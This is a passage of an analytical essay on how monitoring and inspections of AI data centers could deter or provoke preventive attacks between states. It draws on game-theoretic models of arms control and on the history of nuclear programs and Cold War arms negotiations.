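The monitor in the first case would choose the new satellites even if it knew they would bring a 75 percent chance of war, because they reduce its expected loss to 0.3 from the 0.5 it would otherwise lose to a stronger builder. The builder's expected gain, after paying for the investment, falls from 0.4 to zero. Together, the two states waste 0.3 instead of 0.1.

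In this model, the monitor's expected loss equals *C* whenever war is possible and detection falls short of the threshold. Raising the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.7 would not by itself help the monitor, because builders would respond by gambling more often. Until detection is good enough to deter, the monitor benefits only from whatever reduces its losses from attacking.

This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to build trust by gradually improving monitoring. A monitor that doesn't expect to reach the threshold has reason to spend its budget on targeting, and a builder that understands this has reason to distrust requests for more data. The result may matter less in practice, because governments also care about not bombing innocent countries. The model includes this concern only through the cost of the war.

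### How agreed monitoring can make an attack costlier

The analysis so far treats monitoring only as a source of information. Monitoring that the builder has consented to can also raise *C*, even as it reveals targets, because an attack would break a political agreement. Allies that supported the agreement may refuse to help with the attack. Governments that would have tolerated a strike on a secret site may condemn one on a site that inspectors visit every month. The builder will probably expel the inspectors, so the monitor will know less in later years.

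Coe and Vaynman's model excludes this possibility because they assume that greater openness never worsens the monitor's prospects in a conflict. They reason that a state would reveal any facts whose disclosure strengthened its position, with or without an agreement. This is reasonable for facts about military strength, but it doesn't cover what a monitor would lose by attacking a country that had let its inspectors in.

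A penalty can deter an attack without cancelling the whole targeting gain, as long as it makes an attack cost more than the power shift is worth. In the first worked case, the power shift was worth 0.5, and monitoring cut the cost of an attack from 0.6 to 0.3. A penalty of slightly more than 0.2 would raise that cost back above 0.5, and the monitor would no longer attack.

A smaller penalty would not prevent war. If it were only 0.1, the cost of an attack would be 0.4 and the chance of war would be 78 percent, slightly more than with no penalty. The mistaken share would drop from 20 percent to 9 percent. This is the second corollary in reverse, and it means a modest penalty mainly protects innocent builders.

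If the penalty is large enough to rule out any attack, the builder can invest openly and the monitor again loses 0.5. The monitor would then have little reason to sign the agreement unless the builder offered something else, such as limits on how it uses its chips.

A better arrangement would make the penalty for attacking depend on what the inspectors find. Suppose allies would accept an attack after inspectors reported a violation but would punish one based only on suspicion. The attacker might then lose 0.3 with proof and 0.6 without it. The monitor would never attack a builder without evidence, so there would be no mistaken wars. At a detection probability of 0.8 or more, the builder would not invest, because the threat to attack after a proven violation would still be credible.

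Mediocre detection would still be dangerous under this arrangement. With a detection probability of 0.5, every builder would take the risk, and half would be caught and attacked. With a probability just below 0.8, almost 80 percent would be caught and attacked. Allies would also have to trust the inspectors' findings, and the monitor would have to believe that the allies trusted them.

Several conditions would have to hold for the political penalty to outweigh the targeting gain, including that inspections add little to what the monitor already knows about where to strike. If satellites have already located every large data center, the extra danger comes from what inspectors learn inside, such as which cooling system has no backup. How much AI monitoring would add to known locations may differ from site to site.

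The penalty must also apply to sabotage. Allies can punish a missile strike because they know who launched it, but a corrupted training run may look like an engineering failure. If a monitor faces a penalty of 0.3 when caught but has only a one-in-three chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.1, which would be too small in the first case. Inspections might therefore protect a data center from bombs while making its software easier to tamper with.

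The penalty will also deter leaders only if they consider it large compared with the danger they want to prevent. *Demonstrating Restraint* casts doubt on this in a related case, a US promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. The stakes could be so great that ordinary reputational damage would not keep a country to its word. American voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. The same could be true of a promise not to attack inspected data centers, especially if the president said the builder was about to gain a decisive advantage.

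Another objection in that paper applies less well here. The objection is that a country with a decisive lead might no longer care about the repeated dealings through which states usually hold one another to account. But a monitoring state does not become dominant by destroying a rival's data center. It will still need allies and trading partners the next year, so they can still punish it.

Finally, the prospect of losing access discourages an attack only if the monitor would still value that access afterward. In the repeated game, a war that disarms the builder for five years also removes the need to watch it for those five years. The longer the setback, the less the monitor gives up by losing its inspectors. Information that makes a strike more effective therefore also weakens one of the reasons not to strike.

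## Whether early warning delays an attack or prompts one

A monitor that knows its rival is building, and where, may still not know how far the program has come. Early warning can make the monitor patient, because leaders who are sure they will see the builder's last step in time can tolerate the earlier ones. But it can also push them to act, because once they see the last step coming, they know their chance to stop it will soon be gone. Debs and Monteiro's two-period game leaves this out, because an investment in that game pays off in the second period.

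### Watching and waiting

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, treats a weapons program as a series of hurdles. The basic model has two, which could represent producing the nuclear material and turning it into a bomb. Each year the builder has some chance of clearing the next hurdle, and occasionally it clears both at once. The monitor has some chance each year of learning for certain which stage the program has reached, and otherwise learns nothing. When the builder gets the bomb, everyone knows immediately.

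Running the program costs nothing in this model, and without a deal the monitor offers no reward for stopping, so the builder always continues. The monitor tolerates a program that it knows to be at the first hurdle. It attacks if it learns that only the last hurdle remains, or if it has gone so many years without news that it strongly suspects this. (If it would rather accept the builder's success than fight even at the last hurdle, it never attacks, and early warning makes no difference.)

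Bas and Coe calculate how suspicion grows. If both hurdles are equally hard and the builder clears each with a yearly probability of *ε*, then after *i* years without news the monitor should believe that the program has reached the last hurdle with probability

*iε* / (1 + *iε*).

With *ε* at 0.2, that is 17 percent after one silent year and 50 percent after five. Suspicion levels off if the last hurdle is the easier one, because a builder that had reached it would probably have succeeded already, and everyone would know. With a 10 percent yearly chance of clearing the first hurdle and 40 percent for the last, the monitor's suspicion never exceeds about 17 percent. This might not hold for AI, because a developer can keep a powerful system secret, whereas a nuclear test is hard to hide.

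The following invented numbers show how better intelligence affects the risk of war. Each year, the builder has a 20 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, and so a 4 percent chance of clearing both in the same year. The monitor would have an 85 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 50 percent chance after the builder succeeded. If they fought, the monitor would lose the equivalent of 8 percent of the benefit every year from then on, and the builder 5 percent. As before, each year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by 10 percent.

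The monitor gains 0.23 from each year of waiting, because it keeps the whole benefit instead of the 0.77 it can expect from war. If the builder succeeds, the monitor loses 1.98 compared with having attacked in time. So a monitor that expects no further news attacks once the chance of success in the coming year exceeds 0.23/1.98, or about 12 percent. That chance is 4 percent for a program known to be at the first hurdle and 20 percent for one at the last. A monitor that might receive reassuring news is somewhat more willing to wait.

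| Yearly chance of learning the stage | Silent years before an attack | Builder succeeds | Chance of war | Chance of war while the program is still at the first hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 34% | 66% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 42% | 58% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 43% | 57% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 33% | 67% | under 1% |
| 1 | none occur | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Bas and Coe call the wars in the last column mistaken, but *premature* is a clearer word, because the builder is making the feared investment and the monitor is wrong only about its progress. Better intelligence almost eliminates these wars, but it reduces the overall chance of war only at first. A monitor with poor intelligence attacks mostly out of suspicion, so an occasional report that the program is still at the first hurdle makes it wait longer. A monitor with good intelligence has little suspicion left to calm, so further improvements mainly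 help it detect programs at the last hurdle, which it then attacks.

The general result in Bas and Coe follows the same pattern. If intelligence is poor and the monitor is impatient, better intelligence may make war less likely and the builder more likely to succeed. Otherwise, it generally makes war more likely and the builder less likely to succeed. The evidence that this generally holds comes from numerical simulations, because better intelligence has opposing effects and no simple formula shows which is larger.

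Bas and Coe's model seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro's, in which better detection makes war less likely. Debs and Monteiro's builder loses its investment if the monitor attacks, so reliable detection deters it. In Bas and Coe's model, building is free, so detection deters no one. An AI buildout that would earn back its costs even after an attack is closer to Bas and Coe's model.

Bas and Coe also compared their theory with the history of nuclear programs. They counted a program as nearing success when American intelligence thought it might be four years or less from a weapon. They report that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain the character and outcome of most encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. This supports the idea that attackers watch and wait. It is weaker evidence about timing, because they had only American estimates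 and had to use them for other potential attackers, such as Israel.

### Early warning and deals

A deal can change how the monitor acts on its information. In a follow-up article, Bas and Coe find that two states are most likely to reach a nonproliferation deal when the program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. The threat of immediate conflict enforces a late deal, but the monitor has to offer more generous terms. A builder that expects those terms may refuse an early deal and continue its program to get them.

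In the numerical example, suppose the two states make a deal when the builder has one hurdle left. The monitor gives the builder everything the two states save by not fighting, which is worth 0.13 a year. If the builder secretly resumes work, it has a 20 percent chance each year of raising its yearly share by another 0.22. If the monitor catches it first, war follows and the builder loses the 0.13. The deal holds only if the monitor would have at least a 42 percent chance each year of catching resumed work.

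Evidence that work has resumed enforces the deal. Without a deal, that evidence is useless in this model, because the monitor already knows that the builder is working. Governments that improve their intelligence on a rival's progress without negotiating may therefore face the higher risk of war shown in the lower rows of the table and get none of the benefit.

### When not knowing keeps the peace

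*War as a Commitment Problem* gives the standard account that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* accepts this but argues that it happens less often than standard models predict. Because states keep revising their estimates of future shifts, a state that suddenly gains an advantage is less likely to exploit it than earlier theories suggest. The paper reports that tests on power shifts and wars between states support this.

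The example in the first section shows how uncertainty might restrain a monitor, though it is much simpler than the paper's model. In it, an attack was worth 6 to the monitor. Waiting was worth 4.6 if the builder was about to reverse the odds of winning a war, and up to 6.4 if the builder would only make the odds even. If the monitor thinks the larger shift has a 20 percent chance, waiting is worth up to 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 6.4 = 6.04, slightly more than attacking, so peace is possible. If the monitor knew in advance which shift was coming, it would attack when it was the larger one, in 20 of every 100 such rivalries.

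With a 30 percent chance of the larger shift, waiting is worth at most 5.86, and a monitor that cannot tell the cases apart attacks in all 100 rivalries. If it could tell them apart, it would attack in only 30. Lack of information prevents war only when leaders already think the danger is probably modest. Early warning is therefore most likely to provoke war when the monitor would otherwise have discounted the rival, and most likely to prevent it when leaders are already alarmed.

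Uncertainty about how a war would end may also make leaders cautious. Bas and Schub (2016) argue in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that greater uncertainty of this kind makes states more prudent on average. A monitor considering sabotage of a data center would face it if it did not know how the builder would retaliate. Information about the builder's progress would not remove that doubt.

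### Information and reckless speed

Several models of AI races also cover what rivals know about each other. These models are about how recklessly the rivals build, and none includes the option to attack. But they show another way a state might react to learning that it is behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build a transformative AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the safety it chooses, so a team can raise its score by taking more risk, according to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

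In a simple version with two teams, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the higher score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of the races end in disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one gives up all safety to try to win, and the stronger one can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. That lead averages one third, so two thirds of the races end in disaster. Knowledge makes the race safer when one team is far ahead, but it makes close races so dangerous that the average risk rises.

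Knowledge has the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where AI firms can agree to slow down. Each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. This fits an implication of Bas and Coe's work, that quick information helps most when there is an agreement to enforce.

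*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also took their opponent's previous choice into account. A laboratory game is very different from a national AI program. But if governments behave similarly, one that learns from monitoring that it is losing may develop its own AI less safely instead of attacking, so early warning could cause accidents even if it does not cause war.

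### Whether AI has a last step to see

In Bas and Coe's model, the state monitoring a rival's program can wait to attack because the program passes through a recognizable last stage before it succeeds. It is unclear whether AI development has such a stage.

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", is more dangerous than AGI's arrival. During this period, states do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them, and may conclude that striking early is safer than falling behind. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises. She concludes that a faster and more transparent path to AGI could be safer than a slow one, partly because AGI might help governments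 predict how a crisis would unfold.

Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She also says that much of the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders have trouble assessing. She therefore assumes much of what a monitor would need to find out. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks competition at this speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. The editors add that competitive pressure might make transparency less likely.

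Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period could be short even without the policy Kreps recommends.

Bas and Coe's model gives another reason to doubt that speed is safer. They find that a small increase in a program's speed can make war less likely, because the builder finishes before the monitor is ready to attack. A large increase generally makes the monitor attack sooner. In the numerical example, suppose the builder's chance of clearing each hurdle doubles to 40 percent a year. The builder then has a 16 percent chance of clearing both in a single year, which exceeds the monitor's limit of about 12 percent, so the monitor attacks at the start, and better intelligence would not change this. The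 result depends on the monitor being able to look and act only once a year. A monitor that could do both every month could wait longer.

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND raised a more basic difficulty in objecting to MAIM, the sabotage threat proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, they argued, it is hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. If both sides nevertheless planned to attack at some critical moment, each would study the other's AI program with near-paranoid attention and could easily misread it.

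Mazarr nevertheless finds the lack of a threshold somewhat reassuring. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. No single advance would then give one state absolute dominance, and rivals would never face a last chance to prevent it. He believes that leaders will recognize this and feel less tempted to attack. He accepts that this could change if a single, profound threshold emerged, and that leaders who expect a sudden leap might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

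His two points are compatible, since the first concerns states that have committed to attacking at a threshold and the second concerns states that have not. But gradual progress is reassuring only if each step is small compared with the harm and risk of attacking. If the steps add up to a decisive advantage, the monitoring state may regret tolerating them and may at some point decide to attack. Neither side could tell from the evidence when that point was near. Mazarr's own strategy includes gathering as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI programs and formally promising not to attack them. China may not see the intelligence effort as part of that restraint.

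### A false alarm and a missed breakthrough

Suppose the builder's leading AI companies stop releasing new models while their data centers keep running at full capacity. The monitor's analysts know that the companies could be secretly using AI to build much stronger AI, or could have delayed a release because of a safety problem.

Suppose the builder is on the last step in 50 of 1,000 comparable situations. The pattern appears in 45 of those 50 and in about 105 of the other 950, so when analysts see it, the chance that the danger is real is only 30 percent. The monitor would lose 0.5 if the builder succeeded and 0.1 by attacking. Ignoring the alarm therefore carries an expected loss of 0.15, which is more than the loss from attacking.

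The monitor could instead wait three months for a second source that will settle the question. If a builder on the last step has a 10 percent chance of finishing in that time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.042. The monitor waits, and in 70 percent of cases it learns that there was nothing to attack. If the evidence is the same but the builder has an 80 percent chance of finishing in that time, the expected loss rises to 0.126. The monitor then attacks immediately, and 70 percent of its attacks respond to false alarms.

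Now suppose the last step takes three months, and the monitor gets a reliable reading every six months and needs two months to decide on an attack and carry it out. It can stop the builder only if a reading falls in the first month of that step. Five times out of six it will be too late, even though every reading is accurate. Monthly readings would solve the problem. But if the last step took only six weeks, the monitor would be too late even with daily readings, unless it could decide and attack faster. To do that, it would have to keep its saboteurs or missiles ready throughout the buildout, and the builder might take those preparations as early warning of an attack.

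## Why a state may refuse monitoring that would clear it

A builder that is not making the feared investment could end the monitor's suspicion by letting it look. Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the builder decides whether to allow monitoring, shows why such a builder might still refuse.

Their game repeats, and each period has four steps:

1. The monitor either takes costly action against the builder, which ends the game, or offers it a share of a disputed benefit.
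2. The builder opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts the offer or fights.
3. If it has accepted, the builder secretly decides whether to invest, at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability *λ*, and a success becomes known immediately.
4. If the investment has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the builder is open.

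The monitor's action can be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or its own arms buildup. This range matters for AI because an inspector who copied a builder's algorithms could help the monitor win the race without attacking.

Without a deal, the builder invests and stays closed. According to the Coe and Vaynman appendix, it stays closed because openness would make an attack on it more effective, and the monitor would then attack or offer it less. The builder is not trying to hide the investment, since everyone in this equilibrium knows that it is investing.

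In a deal, the builder stops investing and the monitor gives it a larger share, which it will withdraw if it finds that the builder has cheated. A deal without inspections, in which the monitor relies on its own satellites and spies, is possible if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

As before, *δ* discounts the next period's benefits. *S* is the surplus, what the two sides together save by having a deal, and *G* is how much better off the builder would be after a successful investment than after being caught and punished. The formula's right side is the builder's temptation to cheat, and its left side is the reward the builder can expect to lose, either because the investment succeeds and becomes known or because the monitor detects it first.

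Invented numbers illustrate the condition. Suppose *δ* is 0.95, investing costs 0.05 per period, the surplus is 2 and the gain from arming is 8. If each period's investment has a 10 percent chance of success, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.05 = 0.71, and the monitor needs a detection probability of about 0.30. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the temptation is 1.47 and the required probability rises to about 0.72.

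Once the chance of success exceeds about 26 percent, even certain detection would not be enough, because the builder would too often finish before the monitor could respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short. In practice, the length of a period depends on how often the monitor looks and how fast it can react. If the monitor in the 20 percent case looked and reacted twice as often, it would need a detection probability of only about 0.34 at each look.

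### The floor and the ceiling

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum detection probability the *transparency requirement*. When the monitor's own intelligence falls short of it, the builder can make up the difference by admitting inspectors or reporting what it does. If this openness had no effect on how a conflict would go, some level of it short of perfect would always support a deal.

This would be true however tempting it was to cheat. If the monitor could see everything, a builder that cheated would face the same response as one that had never signed. The monitor would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would avoid a conflict.

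Under the *security requirement*, inspections must not reveal so much that the monitor would rather attack, or race ahead, than keep the deal. If verifying compliance takes more openness than this limit allows, no level of openness is acceptable to both sides.

Suppose the monitor in the example would attack if there were no deal. The benefit is worth 1 per period, or 20 in total. A conflict would leave the monitor with 14 and the builder with 4, and would waste the other 2. A builder that had already succeeded could get 12 from a conflict.

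Under a deal with inspections, the builder can expel the inspectors and start building. With a 10 percent chance of success per period, this option is worth about 4.75, so the builder will insist on at least that much. This leaves at most 15.25 for the monitor. If the inspections raise the monitor's payoff from attacking above 15.25, the monitor will break the deal and attack.

The table assumes that the monitor can detect 10 percent of investments without help and that the builder loses whatever the monitor gains in a conflict from inspections.

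| Monitor's gain in a conflict from each extra 10 points of detection | Floor: detection needed to deter cheating | Ceiling: most detection that is safe for the builder | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | no limit | yes |
| 0.2 | 33% | 73% | yes |
| 0.4 | 36% | 41% | barely |
| 0.8 | 47% | 26% | no |

The floor rises with the exposure because a monitoring state that could gain more by attacking is willing to give up less to reward the builder's restraint.

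Faster progress makes a deal harder by raising the floor and lowering the ceiling. If the chance of success per period is 20 percent instead of 10, no deal is possible even with the mild exposure in the second row, because the floor rises to 92 percent and the ceiling drops to 33 percent.

### What a refusal proves

Coe and Vaynman amend Debs and Monteiro's result by arguing that hidden investment can lead to war only if the monitor also cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. The monitor therefore lacks information partly because the builder distrusts it.

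A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Suppose the monitor thinks there is a 30 percent chance the builder is investing, and that a guilty builder would always refuse inspections. If only 10 percent of innocent builders would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 81 percent. If 60 percent of innocent builders would refuse because they fear exposure, it raises the chance to 42 percent. A monitor that overlooks this fear could start a mistaken preventive war. Coe and Vaynman think American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in this way.

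The United States has also refused inspections to protect its secrets. According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons program cited in the Coe and Vaynman appendix, Washington opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefense work. It did so even though it had discovered an enormous Soviet program and was not sure the program had ended.

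A government may propose inspections without wanting them. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad.

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union feared exposure in particular. In 1963, a paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow worried mainly about inspectors finding targets for an attack on its forces. This was an American interpretation of Soviet motives, and few internal Soviet records are available to check it. But in 1959 Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they posed little threat to its military secrets, so it did not oppose inspections on principle.

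### Warships, silos and mobile missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms negotiations from the interwar period and the Cold War. The theory predicts a deal without inspections if a state's own intelligence is good enough, a deal with inspections if they are needed and fairly safe, and no deal otherwise.

The Washington and London Naval Treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new battleship. The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making military aircraft, and France insisted on inspections.

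Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had used them to supervise Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain feared that they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. Its ministers worried partly that France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This differs somewhat from the model, in which the danger comes from the inspecting rival. The American fear that Japan would learn too much about US defenses in the Philippines fits the model better.

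Coe and Vaynman found that each state tended to label as defensive the arms it relied on, and that the powers never agreed on a definition. The historical record therefore offers less support for the idea that the powers limited only offensive weapons.

In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. US officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American missile factories either, because the visits might reveal details of US warheads. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement without inspections. It limited launchers (silos and submarines) instead of the missiles themselves, because satellites could count launchers reliably. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites had made the deal possible.

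The two negotiations also differed because the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which gave it a reason to refuse regardless of inspections. The missiles had changed too. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that military missiles and space rockets looked alike in the early 1960s and used the same launch facilities. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart and attributed this to the differences between them, not to better satellites. Better satellites and clearer differences are compatible explanations, but they suggest different remedies. A monitor can improve its satellites by itself, whereas the builder decides whether its military and civilian equipment look different.

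The talks on intermediate-range missiles are the clearest example of inspections becoming acceptable after they were redesigned. The missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections either.

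In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to only one Soviet missile production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The inspections could miss some violations, but both governments considered them good enough. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the 1987 treaty also ended inspections after a set period to limit what inspectors could learn.

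This case supports the theory because the two sides kept arguing about inspections after settling most other terms. However, the Soviet position changed partly because political leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, might have wanted a deal for other reasons and then judged the risks more leniently. The severity of the trade-off is hard to measure except by what officials said about it while deciding whether to sign.

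### How severe the trade-off could be for AI

Detecting a violation takes more openness if the feared activity is small, fast, spread over many sites or similar to civilian work. A state can safely allow less openness if the sites also hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with nuclear weapons. Plants that make nuclear material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can check them without learning much else. Turning the material into a bomb is a smaller job, which a state could do quickly at any of its many military bases and disguise as conventional explosives testing.

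The largest AI data centers are as hard to hide as a nuclear plant, but the builder can quickly and secretly change what their chips are doing, as with work on a nuclear bomb. If the builder divided a project among smaller sites, inspectors would have to visit more places and see more unrelated work.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspectors to learn much less that a government wants to hide in a country with a free press, where civilian firms with no security role own the relevant sites, than in a secretive country where the military owns them. Data centers that American companies run for ordinary customers should therefore be relatively safe to open to inspectors. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled, which might make inspections riskier for Beijing.

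That would matter to Washington too. In the version of the model where both sides build and monitor, a trade-off that is too severe for either side prevents a deal.

Private ownership does not remove the problem, because companies have their own secrets. The chemical industry, for example, pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. An AI company's algorithms may be worth more to a rival than the location of its cooling plant. If an inspector learned them, the monitoring state could use them to build a competing system as well as to plan sabotage. Inspecting a commercial data center could also expose government secrets if the center does work for an intelligence agency.

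In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies more broadly, using two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and *integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Low distinguishability increases the need for inspections, and high integration increases the harm inspections can do. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in the *dead zone* for arms control.

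They applied this to 24 military technologies. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of the modern era: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

Arms control in space became harder as the technology changed. In 1967, the superpowers agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and included no verification measures, since American officials thought they could identify any such weapons themselves. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites, an ability that could be used to repair or destroy them. Satellites also became important to ordinary military operations and commerce. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. The Soviets wanted to count the US Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the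 Reagan administration warned that inspections could expose sensitive information.

Military nuclear technology is also hard to tell apart from civilian nuclear technology, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe believe this helps explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow and give it less reason to attack.

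Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. In their 2025 essay for the Perry World House collection, they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Verifying limits on the most capable AI models would probably require access to their algorithms, training data and planned uses, and Vaynman and Volpe think no government would find the benefits worth the exposure.

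Their evidence is weaker for AI than this conclusion suggests. The data set leaves out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and the essay describes AI as such an enabling technology. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states lack agreements on the excluded technologies partly because they have little to gain from making them. Failures to limit drones or cyber weapons are therefore suggestive, but they do not show what two states would do if each feared that the other's AI could be decisive.

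The argument also applies more to what an AI system does than to how much hardware a country has. A monitor can count large data centers without seeing any code. The dead zone may therefore rule out an agreement on military uses of AI but still allow one on the size of the buildout, although a limit on size would also restrict civilian AI.

### Making military AI recognizable

In their essay in the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military systems that use AI distinguishable from civilian ones, instead of limiting AI directly. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as digital marks in military AI or separate hardware for it. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of major markets.

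The cartel's proponents say it would work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought only a limited advantage, and the first state with AGI could not eliminate its rivals. They also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because private companies will make most of them.

These assumptions remove much of the danger, because a monitor that believed them would have little reason to attack a data center. But a monitor that feared a decisive breakthrough would also care about the most capable commercial models, and it could learn nothing about those from a mark on military software.

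This condition on the advantage from cheating seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman's finding that a deal is possible however great the temptation to cheat. But their finding applies when openness does not harm the builder, so monitoring can be as complete as necessary. If inspections have to remain limited, a larger advantage makes cheating more attractive, and the deal may fail.

### Politics, ambition and optimism

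Many earlier studies blamed the failure of arms control on domestic politics, since presidents may want an agreement that hawkish legislators reject. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves usually disagree about how much monitoring is enough. If openness were harmless, the two governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring the most skeptical group demanded. This argument is persuasive when the skeptics want better evidence, but it does not account for opponents who would reject any agreement with the rival, or companies that would lose money under one.

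States may also avoid limits because they want to be stronger than their rivals. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that seeks superiority should prefer a deal, because the two sides could agree on the balance of power that a race would produce and save the cost of racing.

This reply works only if both sides agree on who would win. In the model, the only uncertainty is whether the builder is investing. In an AI race, each government might also expect its own companies to come out ahead, and then no division of the benefits would satisfy both. Inspections could correct some of this optimism by showing each side what the other has, but the side that turned out to be behind would have exposed its weakness.

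A state can also make cheating easier to see by giving up civilian activity, an option the model leaves out. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made mechanized armies easier to limit but deprived their economies of cars and trucks. For AI, two governments could ban all data centers above a certain size, whatever their purpose. They could then rely more on satellites and less on inspectors to check compliance, but both countries would lose the commercial services those data centers would have provided.

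## What attacks on inspected and uninspected nuclear programs show

Nuclear programs provide the longest record of states watching a rival build something they feared. If the reassurance thesis is right, states that expected to be caught building weapons should have held back, and states that were not building them should have been able to prove it. If the exposure thesis is right, states watching a rival should have attacked once they knew where to strike and held back when they did not.

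The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks took place in wars that had started for other reasons. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a broader campaign against Iranian industry. Such raids reveal little about the effects of monitoring. The cases below are more informative because the decision to attack or hold back depended largely on the nuclear program itself.

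### The Soviet Union and China

After 1945, American leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but not how far it had come or where all the important plants were. They did not yet have the spy planes and satellites that later photographed the country. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test, but the test took place in August 1949. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, describes this lack of intelligence as typical of the early Cold War and credits satellites with ending it.

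The United States did not attack, which fits the exposure thesis because it could not bomb plants it had not found. But it also had other reasons to hold back. It had few atomic bombs, a war would have meant fighting the Soviet army that had just defeated Germany, and the mistaken estimate made waiting look safe. The case also fits the reassurance thesis, because the Soviet Union expected its program to stay hidden, went ahead, and succeeded.

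China is a better test because the United States could see much more. By the early 1960s, satellites and U-2 spy planes were photographing Chinese nuclear sites. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force against the program, according to Fuhrmann. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

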